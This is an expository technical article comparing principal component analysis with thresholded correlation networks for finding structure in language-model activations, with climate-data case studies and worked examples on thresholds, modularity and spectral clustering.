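# Thresholded correlation networks and principal components as ways to find structure in neural network activations

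## Two ways to read a table of correlated activations

A language model is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes hundreds or thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers studying a model often start with one behaviour and search for the parts that produce it. They can also start without a particular behaviour in mind, by recording activations over a large body of text, finding which ones rise and fall together, and looking for structure in those correlations.

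Principal component analysis (PCA) and correlation network analysis both look for structure in a table of correlated activations. PCA finds a small number of directions that account for most of the variation in the activations. Correlation network analysis draws a graph that links any two parts whose activity is strongly correlated, then studies the shape of the graph. Both methods are much older than language models, and climate scientists have used both on the same data.

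### The activation matrix

Both methods start from a table of activations, the matrix $X$, with one row for each of $M$ inputs (usually tokens) and one column for each of $N$ units. The entry $x_{ti}$ is the value of unit $i$ on input $t$. The analyst chooses what counts as a unit, and this choice varies a good deal across published work.

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use the coordinates of the hidden state, the vector that each layer passes to the next, and call them neurons. The small model Pythia-160M has 768 per layer, and Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), neurons are instead the outputs of the feed-forward block inside each layer.

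An attention head is a larger unit that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its output is a vector, which must be reduced to one number before it can fill a column. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the vector's length, which gives 1,024 columns for Llama-3.1-8B. This discards the vector's direction, so two heads that write unrelated content at the same moments look alike.

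The last common choice is the sparse feature. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small auxiliary network, learns these features by rebuilding each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each feature corresponds to one direction, and its column holds that direction's weight on each token, so most entries are zero.

From the table comes a measure of how far two units move together. Their covariance is

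$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{t=1}^{M}(x_{ti}-\bar{x}_i)(x_{tj}-\bar{x}_j),$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the mean of unit $i$ over all inputs. The Pearson correlation divides out the scale of each unit:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}}.$$

The correlation between two units' activations ranges from −1, where one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, through 0, where they have no linear relation, to +1. The table of these values is the correlation matrix $R$, which is symmetric and has ones on its diagonal.

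### Principal components

PCA looks for the weighted sum of units that varies most across the inputs. Write the weights as a vector $v$ of length one. The variance of the weighted sum is $v^\top S v$, and the vectors that maximise it, each at right angles to those before it, are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix:

$$S v_k = \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$$

Each $v_k$ is a principal component, though some authors keep that name for the weighted sum. Climate scientists call $v_k$ an empirical orthogonal function, or EOF. The entries of $v_k$, called loadings, are the units' weights, and $\lambda_k$ divided by the sum of the eigenvalues is the share of the total variance that the component explains. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so only the relative signs and sizes of its loadings are meaningful.

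In practice software seldom solves the eigenproblem directly. It subtracts the mean from each column of $X$ and factorises the centred table $X^*$ by singular value decomposition (SVD):

$$X^* = U D V^\top.$$

The columns of $V$ are the components $v_k$, and $UD$ gives the value of each component on each input. The diagonal entries $d_k$ of $D$ satisfy $\lambda_k = d_k^2/(M-1)$. Keeping the first $q$ terms approximates the table with the smallest squared error possible for any $q$ directions.

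Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, illustrate the result with nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth. The loadings on the first component all have the same sign, so it measures overall size. The second contrasts three length measurements with six of height and width, so it describes shape. Together they explain more than 95% of the variance, so two components can replace the nine measurements with little loss.

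The same procedure works on $R$ in place of $S$, but it generally gives different components. Covariance depends on scale, so a unit with a large range can dominate the first component of $S$ for that reason alone. Jolliffe and Cadima note that the components of the two matrices are not directly related, and that it often takes more correlation components to explain the same share of variance. The choice of matrix hardly matters for the teeth, since all nine measurements have similar variances, but it can matter a lot in a language model, where a few coordinates of the hidden state often vary far more than the rest.

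Differences in scale can make a comparison between PCA and a correlation network misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose one unit has a variance of 100 and is uncorrelated with two others, which each have a variance of 1 and correlate with each other at 0.9. The first component of the covariance matrix is the high-variance unit alone, with 98% of the variance. A correlation network with a cut-off of 0.5 links the other two units and leaves the high-variance one isolated. PCA finds the same pair when applied to the correlation matrix, where the pair forms the first component, with 63% of the variance. The network's different result therefore comes from dividing by scale rather than from the graph.

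A fair comparison therefore has to give both methods the same correlation matrix $R$, so that any difference in the results comes from what each method does with it. *How complex climate networks complement eigen techniques for the statistical analysis* (Donges, Petrova and colleagues, 2013) does this for climate data, computing the components from the same matrix that it thresholds.

### From correlations to a graph

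*Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard workflow of collecting the data, computing the correlation matrix, turning it into a graph, and measuring the graph. Most of the choices are in the third step.

A thresholded correlation network needs a rule for negative correlations. Donges, Zou and colleagues (2009), in *Complex networks in climate dynamics*, take absolute values because a strong negative correlation indicates dependence as much as a strong positive one does. Li and colleagues set negative correlations to zero, partly because their method of finding communities cannot handle negative weights. Taking absolute values hides whether two units switch on together or one switches on whenever the other switches off. Setting negative correlations to zero removes the link between units that switch in opposition. A principal component keeps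 that opposition by giving the two units loadings of opposite sign.

Next comes the cut-off $\tau$. In the version with absolute values, the graph's adjacency matrix is

$$A_{ij} = \Theta\left(|R_{ij}|-\tau\right) - \delta_{ij}.$$

The step function $\Theta$ equals 1 when its argument is zero or more and 0 otherwise, and $\delta_{ij}$, which is 1 only when $i=j$, removes the link from each unit to itself. Because this threshold is hard, at $\tau = 0.5$ correlations of 0.51 and 0.95 produce identical links, while a correlation of 0.49 produces no link. A weighted graph preserves some of the information this discards by using the value of each correlation as the strength of its link.

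Some analysts fix the threshold $\tau$. Others fix the link density, the share of all possible links that are present, and choose $\tau$ to match. In the 2013 study, Donges and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.27 for rainfall data and 0.67 for air temperatures to get the same density of 1%, so the threshold and the density are each hard to interpret without the other. According to Masuda and colleagues, there is no consensus on how to choose the threshold, although results are often sensitive to it.

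A few measures describe the graph. An example with seven units, A to G, illustrates them. A, B and C are all linked to one another, as are E, F and G, and D is linked to C and E.

The degree of a unit is its number of links, $k_i=\sum_j A_{ij}$. C and E have degree 3, and the others have degree 2. A unit with far more links than average is a hub.

The clustering coefficient is the share of a unit's pairs of neighbours that are themselves linked:

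$$C_i = \frac{e_i}{k_i(k_i-1)/2},$$

where $e_i$ counts the links among the neighbours of $i$. It is 1 for A, whose two neighbours are linked to each other, one third for C, and 0 for D.

Betweenness measures how often a unit lies on the shortest routes between others:

$$b_i = \sum_{j<k;\; j,k\neq i}\frac{n_{jk}(i)}{n_{jk}},$$

with $n_{jk}$ the number of shortest paths from $j$ to $k$ and $n_{jk}(i)$ the number of those that pass through $i$. All nine pairs with one end in each triangle have to go through D, so its betweenness is 9, the highest in the graph, though no unit has fewer links. D is a bridge. Paths, triangles and communities are what Donges and colleagues mean by higher-order structure, that is, patterns made of two or more links. The term does not refer to a statistical dependence among three or more units at once, which no table of pairwise correlations could establish.

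Communities, or modules, are groups of units with dense links inside and few links out. The usual score for a proposed division is modularity:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

The sum runs over the communities, where $m$ is the number of links in the whole graph, $L_c$ is the number inside community $c$, and $K_c$ is the sum of the degrees of its units. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the community, and the second is the share expected there in a random graph that preserves each unit's degree on average. This random graph is the null model, and a different one would give a different score. In a weighted graph, sums of link weights replace the link counts. For the seven units, a single community that holds everything scores 0, while a split into two groups around the triangles scores 0.37, whichever group D joins. Because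 this kind of division must put D in one of the groups, it cannot show that D belongs to neither.

Finding the division with the highest $Q$ is computationally intractable for large graphs, so most studies use a shortcut called the Louvain algorithm, from *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008). It starts with each unit in its own community. It then moves each unit in turn to the neighbouring community that raises $Q$ the most, or leaves it in place if no move helps, and repeats this until no unit moves. Next, it merges each community into a single node, adds up the links between communities, and repeats the whole procedure on the smaller graph until $Q$ stops rising.

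The algorithm is fast, but the good division it finds may not be the best one, and the result can depend on the order in which it visits the units. The division with the highest modularity can also merge distinct groups. On a ring of 30 tight groups of five units, with one link between each group and the next, it merges the groups in pairs. Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023), in a retrospective that reuses the title *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, acknowledge that maximising modularity finds communities even in random graphs. A list of modules from Louvain is therefore not evidence of modular organisation unless someone has compared it with results from randomised data.

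### Where the network method came from

Tsonis and Roebber (2004), in *The architecture of the climate network*, built the first climate network. They covered the globe with 2,664 grid points. For each point, they took the monthly height of a fixed pressure level in the atmosphere from 1948 to 1999 and subtracted the average for that calendar month. To keep the annual cycle from creating correlations, they used only December, January and February, which left 156 values per point. They linked two points if their correlation was at least 0.5, which connected about 400,000 of the 3.5 million pairs. The tropics formed an almost fully connected block. At higher latitudes, a few regions had far more links than the rest, and these matched patterns that meteorologists already knew. Tsonis and Roebber reported that the network had both strong clustering and short paths at any threshold between 0.4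 and 0.9.

Neuroscientists arrived at the same construction through functional connectivity, the correlation between activity in different parts of the brain. Li and colleagues cite 1995 brain-imaging work by Biswal and colleagues for this concept. Two regions can be functionally linked without a nerve fibre running between them, because both may respond to a third. *Untangling the brain web* (2021), a history of the field, credits Eguíluz, Chialvo and colleagues with the first very large network of this type, dating from 2003. For the resulting paper, *Scale-free brain functional networks*, they took about 147,000 small volumes of brain, typically measured 400 times each, and linked pairs whose correlation exceeded a positive threshold. The graph had on average 31,503 nodes at a threshold of 0.6 and 4,891 at 0.8.

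Language model researchers have borrowed openly from the brain literature. Li and colleagues treat running a model on varied text as the counterpart of scanning a brain at rest, but they stress that they are borrowing the analysis and making no biological claim.

Correlation networks built from activations share a weakness with climate networks. In *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction*, Haas, Goswami and von Luxburg (2023) stress that the correlations behind a climate network are only estimates from a finite sample, which they say researchers often ignore. Tsonis and Roebber estimated millions of correlations from 156 values. A language model can supply far more data. Li and colleagues used about 49,000 tokens for their 1,024 heads, though neighbouring tokens are hardly independent samples. Zheng and colleagues compute a separate matrix for each sequence of 256 to 1,024 tokens, so in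 their larger models each matrix is estimated from fewer samples than it has units.

### What a graph would have to add

The graph could plausibly reveal small groups of units that are hard to find with PCA. PCA ranks patterns by variance, and a tight group of ten units among a thousand can account for at most 1% of the variance in a correlation matrix. Such a group may appear far down the list of components or be spread across several of them, but it forms a conspicuous cluster in a graph. Hubs are less likely to reveal something new, because a unit's degree tends to follow its loading on the first component when that component dominates.

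But thresholding can also create patterns. Suppose that in the seven-unit example, correlations are 0.8 inside each triangle, 0.55 between C and D, 0.52 between D and E, and 0.48 between C and E. Every other pair's correlation is the product of the correlations along the shortest chain between them, so none of these exceeds 0.44. A cut-off of 0.50 gives the graph described earlier, with D as the bridge. At 0.46, a link joins C directly to E, so the shortest paths no longer pass through D and its betweenness drops from 9 to 0. At 0.53, D is linked only to C, nothing connects the triangles, and D's betweenness is again 0. The two modules appear at all three cut-offs, but D is a bridge only when the cut-off is between 0.48 and 0.52.

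PCA on the same seven units gives a first component with roughly equal loadings on every unit, explaining about 59% of the variance. The second component explains about 22% and has loadings of opposite sign on the two triangles, with D close to zero, so it shows both the modules and D's place midway between them. The graph adds that every path between the modules goes through D, but this depends on the choice of $\tau$.

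If one unit correlates strongly with two others, those two tend to correlate with each other, so a thresholded graph fills with triangles. Eguíluz and colleagues warned that this inflates the clustering coefficient, and Masuda and colleagues report high clustering even in networks built from independent random data. In a language model, attention heads can also correlate merely because they all read from the residual stream, a running total that all earlier layers have added to.

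For a given correlation matrix, the first question is whether the graph reveals modules, bridges or hubs that the leading components do not. The second is whether those patterns reflect the model's activations or are artifacts of the threshold. To test this, we can check whether they persist when the cut-off changes and exceed what a suitable null model produces. Even a pattern that passes both tests only describes correlations on one body of text. Only an intervention on the units can show whether the model's output depends on it.

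## What the mathematics says each method can show

PCA and a thresholded network can start from the same correlation matrix $R$, so algebra can settle part of the comparison without any data. It shows when a unit's degree only repeats the information in its loading on the first component. It also limits the senses in which PCA can miss a structure that the graph contains.

### When degree repeats the first component

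Donges and colleagues begin by writing the correlation matrix as a sum over its eigenvectors. For units $i$ and $j$,

$$R_{ij} = \sum_{r=1}^{N} \lambda_r v_{ir} v_{jr},$$

where $v_{ir}$ is the loading of unit $i$ on component $r$. A component raises the correlation between two units if their loadings on it have the same sign, and lowers it if the signs differ.

If the first eigenvalue is much larger than the others, the first term can stand in for the whole sum:

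$$R_{ij} \approx \lambda_1 v_{i1} v_{j1}.$$

The threshold rule then links $i$ and $j$ when $\lambda_1 |v_{i1}||v_{j1}| \ge \tau$. Counting the partners that pass gives the degree:

$$k_i \approx \sum_{j \ne i} \Theta\left(\lambda_1 |v_{i1}||v_{j1}| - \tau\right).$$

Units $i$ and $j$ are linked if $|v_{j1}|$ is at least $\tau/(\lambda_1|v_{i1}|)$. This minimum falls as $|v_{i1}|$ grows, so a unit never has fewer links than another unit with a smaller absolute loading. Ranking hubs by their number of links therefore amounts to ranking them by absolute loading, which is why the two maps look so alike in the rainfall data that Donges and colleagues studied.

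The approximation also rules out separate modules. Every other unit has its strongest correlation with the unit that has the largest loading, so if it has any links, one of them must be to that unit. The graph therefore has a single core, whatever the threshold. If a real correlation network splits into separate modules, components after the first must have shaped it.

The approximation can fail for some pairs even when the first eigenvalue is large. The first component explains a share $h_i = \lambda_1 v_{i1}^2$ of the variance of unit $i$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in $R_{ij}$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)}$. If the component explains 90% of each unit's variance, the error cannot exceed 0.1. If it explains half, the error can reach 0.5, which is enough to create or remove almost any link.

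Suppose that 990 units all correlate with one another at 0.3, while ten more correlate with one another at 0.9 and not at all with the 990. The first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 297.7 and the second is 9.1. At a cut-off of 0.25, degree follows the first component, because each of the 990 units has 989 links and each of the ten has 9. At a cut-off of 0.5, the 990 units lose all their links and the ten keep theirs. Degree then follows the second component, because the ten units have zero loadings on the first component and are the only units with nonzero loadings on the second.

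Donges and colleagues point out that the resemblance between degree and the first component must disappear at extreme thresholds, where every unit has the same degree. They suggest that the threshold at which the resemblance peaks might be a principled choice, because the network would hold the most information about linear dependence there. This seems the wrong rule for anyone who wants the graph to add something to PCA, because it selects the graph whose degrees most resemble the first component.

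### What the full set of components contains

With every component included, the formula for degree is exact:

$$k_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \Theta\left(\left|\sum_{r=1}^{N} \lambda_r v_{ir} v_{jr}\right| - \tau\right).$$

The same substitution works for link density, clustering, betweenness and any other measure of the graph, since they all depend only on the adjacency matrix, which depends only on $R$ and $\tau$. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues together rebuild $R$ exactly, but they cannot be recovered from the graph, because it records only whether each correlation reached the cut-off.

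The full decomposition of the correlation matrix $R$ contains all the information in the graph, because the graph is computed from $R$ alone. If someone reports that "SVD misses" a module or a bridge, and both methods used the same $R$, the structure is still in the full decomposition. The analyst may have discarded the components that carry it, the components may mix it with other structure, or it may be too hard to read from the loadings. Masuda and colleagues want correlation networks to produce knowledge that standard methods such as PCA do not. Any such knowledge has to come from how the graph summarises $R$.

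Discarding components is most harmful when the structure consists of many small groups. For example, 1,000 units might form 100 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between units in the same group and 0 between units in different groups. Each group contributes an eigenvalue of 5.5, or 0.55% of the total variance. An analyst who keeps ten components gets ten arbitrary mixtures of the groups and loses most of the structure. Linking only the pairs with a correlation above 0.3 reveals all 100 groups and uses 4,500 links in total, less than 1% of those possible.

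Thresholding does badly on the opposite pattern, in which many units are weakly correlated. If one weak signal gives every pair of the 1,000 units a correlation of 0.2, the first principal component explains 20% of the variance, but a graph with a cut-off of 0.3 has no edges. Truncated PCA suits structure that a few directions can describe, even if the individual correlations are weak, whereas thresholding suits structure that consists of a few strong correlations, even if many directions would be needed to describe it.

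Some structure is hard to see in the principal components even when all of them are available. *How complex climate networks complement eigen techniques* gives the clustering coefficient as an example. Written in terms of eigenvectors, it becomes a long expression that conveys almost nothing, and the expressions for path-based measures such as betweenness are worse. The definition in terms of neighbours and links is much easier to understand. This is a good reason to describe $R$ as a network, but it does not show that the network detects anything the components miss.

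PCA also gives each component a value on every input, so a researcher can look up the tokens on which a component is high. A graph built from $R$ has no record of individual inputs. Climate scientists who want to know when a pattern appears build a separate network for each window of time, and Donges and colleagues found no direct formula connecting these changing networks to the components' time series. For a language model, the equivalent is to split the text into subsets and build a graph for each.

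Neither method can detect structure that does not appear in pairwise correlations. Suppose two units take the values +1 and −1 independently and with equal probability, and a third unit equals their product. Any two of the units determine the third, yet all three correlations are zero. The correlation matrix is the same as for three unrelated units, so PCA finds equal variance in every direction and the graph has no links.

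Network analysts can replace the Pearson correlation with a measure such as mutual information, which also responds to nonlinear relations between two units and can reveal links that $R$ does not contain. But Donges and colleagues note that their derivation applies to any symmetric measure of similarity, so the eigenvectors of the new matrix would contain the new links too. Either method could therefore benefit from the new measure.

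### Twelve units in three blocks

A small example shows how the choice of threshold and the mixing of components play out. Twelve units form three blocks of four, called A, B and C, and the correlation between two units depends only on their blocks. Archakov and Hansen (2020), in *A Canonical Representation of Block Matrices*, give a formula for the eigenvalues of such a matrix, part of which Cadima, Calheiros and Preto (2010), in *The eigenstructure of block-structured correlation matrices*, had found earlier. If block $a$ has $n_a$ units, with correlation $\rho_{aa}$ inside it and $\rho_{ab}$ between it and block $b$, the eigenvalues that describe whole blocks are those of a small matrix $G$ with one row per block:

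$$G_{aa} = 1 + (n_a - 1)\rho_{aa}, \qquad G_{ab} = \rho_{ab}\sqrt{n_a n_b}.$$

The other eigenvalues equal $1-\rho_{aa}$, repeated $n_a - 1$ times for each block $a$, and their eigenvectors describe differences among units in the same block. For blocks of four, the diagonal entries of $G$ are $1+3\rho_{aa}$ and the off-diagonal entries are $4\rho_{ab}$. Three versions of the example differ only in how strongly the blocks correlate with each other.

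| Version | Correlations | Three leading eigenvalues | Cut-offs that separate all three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate blocks | 0.5 within blocks, 0 between them | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | above 0, up to 0.5 |
| Common signal | 0.75 within blocks, 0.5 between them | 7.25, 1.25, 1.25 | above 0.5, up to 0.75 |
| Partly shared signal | 0.5 within A, 0.8 within B and within C, 0.6 between B and C, 0 between A and the rest | 5.8, 2.5, 1.0 | none |

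**Separate blocks.** A cut-off of 0.3 recovers the blocks perfectly, linking each unit only to the other three in its block.

PCA has more trouble, because the eigenvalue 2.5 occurs three times. When an eigenvalue repeats, any perpendicular directions in the space its eigenvectors span are equally good solutions. The software may return one block per component, or it may return one component with equal loadings on all twelve units, a second that contrasts A with B, and a third that contrasts A and B together with C. In the second case, a reader could easily mistake the first component for a signal common to every unit, although the blocks are uncorrelated.

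In real data the eigenvalues are never exactly equal, so small differences in the correlations determine how the components mix the blocks. If every correlation between blocks is 0.01 instead of 0, the eigenvalues become 2.58, 2.46 and 2.46, and the first component loads equally on all twelve units. If the correlations between blocks stay at 0 but those inside A are 0.51, the first component loads only on A. The graph thresholded at 0.3 is the same in both cases.

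*Performance Analysis of Spectral Clustering on Compressed, Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (2010) describes the same instability in a related method. The bound on how far an eigenvector can move is the size of the disturbance divided by the gap to the next eigenvalue, so the bound is too large to be useful when the gap is close to zero. Individual eigenvectors can rotate a lot within the space they span together while that space barely changes. When two runs of PCA give different components, it therefore makes sense to compare the spaces those components span before concluding that the structure has changed.

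**Undoing the mixture.** A threshold is not the only way to recover the separate blocks. Statisticians have long rotated principal components to make them easier to interpret, most often with a method called varimax. Let $V$ hold the loadings on the components the analyst has kept. Varimax looks for the rotation $O$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{c} (VO)_{ic}^4.$$

(The full criterion subtracts a second term, which is constant here because the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors.) Because the loadings are raised to the fourth power, the sum is larger when a few are large than when many are middling. It is 0.33 for the mixed components described above and 0.75, the highest possible value, for components that each contain a single block, so varimax finds the blocks. The rotation does not change how well the three components together approximate the data.

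Rohe and Zeng (2020) prove in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that varimax rotation can recover independent signals whose distributions have heavier tails than a Gaussian, as measured by kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and any signal that is zero on more than five sixths of tokens exceeds this, so such signals would qualify if they are also independent. Critics have objected that rotation is arbitrary, because every rotation fits the data equally well if the underlying signals are Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng reply that the Gaussian is the only distribution for which independent signals look the same after any rotation.

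Rohe and Zeng's main example is a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the 102,660 words that may appear in them. When they plot the leading components against one another, the articles form streaks that radiate from the centre at odd angles. After varimax, the streaks lie along the axes, so most articles score close to zero on most of the rotated components. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) works out when varimax succeeds and when it fails as the number of signals grows and their tails get lighter, which matters for any model with many signals to separate.

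Independent component analysis (ICA) similarly rotates the values that the components take on each input until they are as statistically independent as possible. PCA and the thresholded graph use only the correlation matrix, but ICA uses more, so two data sets with identical correlations can have different independent components. In the example, ICA would recover the three block signals if they were independent and non-Gaussian. It would fail if they were Gaussian, but varimax on the loadings and the threshold would still work because they rely on each unit belonging to only one block.

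If we add the same signal to all twelve units, with as much variance as each unit had before, and rescale, the correlations rise to 0.75 within blocks and 0.5 between them. Input that many units share could have this effect in a transformer.

The cut-off of 0.3 that worked before now links all 66 pairs, so the network no longer shows the three blocks. A cut-off of 0.6 recovers them. Fixing the link density at 27% would have produced the three blocks both times, because the common signal raises all the correlations without changing their order.

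PCA isolates the common signal in the first component, which has equal loadings on every unit and explains 60% of the variance. The next two components contrast the blocks. Both have eigenvalue 1.25, so the particular contrasts are again arbitrary, but together they distinguish all three blocks. The first component alone does not reveal the blocks. Applying varimax to the first three components recovers the blocks but spreads the common signal across all three rotated components.

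The one-component formula for degree also fails badly in this version. The first component alone implies a correlation of $7.25/12 \approx 0.604$ for every pair, so at a cut-off of 0.6 the formula predicts 11 links per unit, when each unit actually has 3.

Suppose that only B and C receive a common signal, which makes up 60% of their variance, and that block A is unchanged. At any threshold up to 0.5, A appears as a block, but B and C form a single group of eight. Between 0.5 and 0.6, A's units lose their links while B and C are still merged. Above 0.6, B and C separate, but A's units still have no links. No single threshold recovers all three blocks, even one chosen to give a fixed link density.

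*Community detection for correlation matrices* (MacMahon and Garlaschelli, 2013), whose main application is stock prices, identifies this as a general weakness of thresholded networks. A module's internal correlations may be weak compared with the strongest in the data but still much stronger than its correlations with anything else. A single global threshold removes such a module. An analyst can find A at low thresholds and B and C at high ones, but then needs a further rule to combine the results.

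Three principal components are enough here. The eigenvalues are all different, so there is no arbitrary mixing. The first component loads equally on B and C and not on A, the second loads only on A, and the third contrasts B with C. But the third explains only 8% of the variance, so someone who keeps only the first two, which together explain 69%, will see B and C as one block.

### A cut-off that creates a bridge

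Thresholding can also distort how units relate to one another. In a network of three units, P, Q and S, suppose Q correlates at 0.6 with both P and S, while P and S correlate with each other at 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps the two links to Q and drops the link between P and S. The only remaining path from P to S runs through Q, which makes Q a bridge between them.

This bridge would pass a check for stability, because it is present at every cut-off above 0.2 and up to 0.6. The bridge in the previous section's seven-unit example existed only in a narrow range of cut-offs. The correlations do not support the reading, suggested by the graph, that something passes from P to S through Q. If Q were the only connection between P and S in a linear chain, their correlation would be $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. It is 0.2, and once the linear effect of Q is removed, the correlation between P and S is −0.25.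 The correlations are equally consistent with Q adding up two weakly related inputs. The graph cannot distinguish these cases, because correlations of 0.36 and 0.2 both fall below the cut-off and produce no edge between P and S.

The eigenvectors account for the missing link between P and S. The first component has loadings of 0.53 on P, 0.66 on Q and 0.53 on S, and explains 65% of the variance. Alone, it implies a correlation of about 0.55 between P and S, which is above the threshold. The second component has loadings of opposite sign on P and S and zero on Q, and it subtracts 0.40. The third adds 0.05, for a total of 0.20. Thresholding the correlations implied by the first component gives a triangle, while using all three components gives a chain. PCA describes the same correlations as a signal common to the three units plus a contrast between P and S, with Q halfway between them. This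 description does not imply that P and S are unconnected.

### Community detection with eigenvectors

The contrast between the two methods weakens further when the analyst looks for communities, because several ways of finding them use eigenvectors themselves. One is spectral clustering, which von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, sets out step by step. Let $W$ hold the weights of the links, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with the total weight at each unit. The graph Laplacian is $L = D - W$. For any assignment of a number $f_i$ to each unit,

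$$f^\top L f = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2.$$

This is small when strongly linked units have similar numbers. Spectral clustering computes the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues, one for each group the analyst wants. Each unit's entries in those eigenvectors are its coordinates in space, and the standard k-means algorithm groups nearby units.

If the graph consists of disconnected pieces, any vector that is constant on each piece brings the expression to zero. The eigenvalue 0 then occurs once for each piece, and its eigenvectors are arbitrary mixtures of the pieces, as the principal components were for the separate blocks. *The Hidden Convexity of Spectral Clustering* (2014) also notes that the entries need not mark the groups, because the eigenvectors are determined only up to a rotation. K-means still finds the groups if each unit is treated as a point with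 its eigenvector entries as coordinates, because a rotation does not change the distances between points. K-means works on principal components too. In the example with separate blocks, units of the same block have identical loadings on the three leading components, whichever mixture the software returns.

Spectral clustering uses the same vectors as PCA when the link weights are the correlations themselves, none is negative, and every unit's correlations add up to the same total $d$. Then $L = dI - R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues are the leading principal components of $R$. The versions with separate blocks and with a common signal both satisfy these conditions. When the totals differ between units, the two methods generally use different vectors.

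Modularity leads to eigenvectors too. Newman, in *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices*, defines the modularity matrix, which subtracts from each link the number of links that the null model leads one to expect:

$$B_{ij} = A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}.$$

A division of a network into two groups can be written as a vector $s$, where $s_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on which group unit $i$ is in. The modularity of the division is then $s^\top B s/4m$. If the entries of $s$ could be any real numbers, with the length of the vector fixed, the leading eigenvector of $B$ would give the highest modularity. Newman therefore computes that eigenvector and groups the units by the sign of their entries. On a network of 62 dolphins that later split into two groups, this method placed all but three animals correctly.

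Newman calls the method a kind of "principal components analysis for networks". Both methods use eigenvectors, and their matrices are also built in a similar way. A covariance is the average product of two variables minus the product of their averages, which is what the average product would be if they were uncorrelated. Each entry of the modularity matrix is likewise the number of edges between two nodes minus the number expected by chance.

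Applying Newman's method to the thresholded graph of the separate blocks produces the same ambiguity again. The leading eigenvalue of the modularity matrix is 3 and occurs twice, so the leading eigenvector is an arbitrary mixture of contrasts between the blocks. This ambiguity remains even though the threshold has removed every link between the blocks. Resolving it requires a further step that assigns each unit to one group, either by k-means or by listing the disconnected pieces.

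The approaches still differ in two ways. A hard threshold is nonlinear, and community detection compares the links with a null model. But this comparison can amount to removing a principal component. MacMahon and Garlaschelli show this by replacing links with correlations in the usual formula for modularity, including each unit's correlation with itself. The expected correlation between two units is then the product of their correlations with the sum of all the units' standardised activations. The null model therefore assumes that a single common signal explains every correlation.

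In the example with a common signal, this expected value is 0.604 for every pair, which equals the first principal component's contribution. Subtracting it leaves 0.146 within blocks and −0.104 between them. Modularity then separates the three blocks without any threshold, but removing the first component and grouping the units by what remains would also separate them.

MacMahon and Garlaschelli propose a different null model that accounts for both the common signal and the correlations that noise produces in a finite sample. *Mesoscopic Structure of the Stock Market and Portfolio Optimization* (2021) applies it to share prices and notes that the resulting modularity matrix is the eigenvector expansion of $R$ without the dominant component or those at the level of noise. This type of community detection is PCA with a particular choice of components, followed by a search for the best grouping.

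The choice of null model can change the result even when there is no threshold. In the example with a partly shared signal, with correlations as link weights, the ordinary modularity score is 0.18 for the division into A, B and C, and 0.23 for A against a merged B and C. Merging B and C raises the score because the correlation between their units is 0.6, while the average weight expected under the null model is 0.52. The third principal component still distinguishes the two blocks.

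## Climate data analysed both ways

Algebraically, a map of node degree should add little to PCA when one component dominates the correlation matrix. *How complex climate networks complement eigen techniques* tests this on rainfall and air temperature data. It is also the model for the claim that a network can show structure the components do not.

| | Rainfall | Air temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 13,834 | 10,224 |
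| Monthly values per point | 168 (1992–2005) | 720 (1948–2007) |
| Threshold for a link density of 1% | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Links, approximately | 957,000 | 523,000 |
| Leading components | the first stands apart | the first two explain similar variance |
| Degree map | close to the first component | less like the first component |
| Betweenness map | resembles the first component | thin lines, mostly unlike the first three components |

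The rainfall data combine satellite measurements over the oceans with land records from the Global Precipitation Climatology Centre. The temperatures come from a reanalysis, which uses a weather model to reconstruct past conditions from observations. Both tables contain anomalies, which are departures from the usual value for each calendar month.

### Rainfall

The first rainfall component has its strongest loadings in the equatorial Pacific. It describes the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, an irregular warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall across much of the world. The grid points with the most links lie in the same regions, as do those where the component explains the largest share of local variance.

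The degree map adds little to the principal component and omits its signs, which distinguish regions that turn wetter from regions that turn drier at the same time. To recover this distinction from the network, an analyst has to look at which regions the hubs link to.

The match between degree and the first component depends on the threshold. At a range of thresholds, the study correlates the degree of each grid point with the absolute value of its loading. The correlation is high at intermediate thresholds, which are typical of climate networks, and drops at lower and higher ones. It is mostly lower for the second component.

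An invented example shows why degree matches the loadings best at intermediate cut-offs. Suppose many units share one signal and nothing else, and their correlations with that signal are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correlation between two units is then the product of their correlations with the signal. At a cut-off of 0.01, nearly every pair of units is linked, so degree hardly varies, and its correlation with the loadings is only 0.48. At 0.3 the correlation is 0.97. At 0.9 it drops to 0.46, because more than nine tenths of the units have no links and therefore have the same degree despite their different loadings.

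In real climate fields, the match between the network and the first component probably weakens faster at high cut-offs. The strongest correlations tend to join neighbouring grid points, which share local weather that the first component does not describe.

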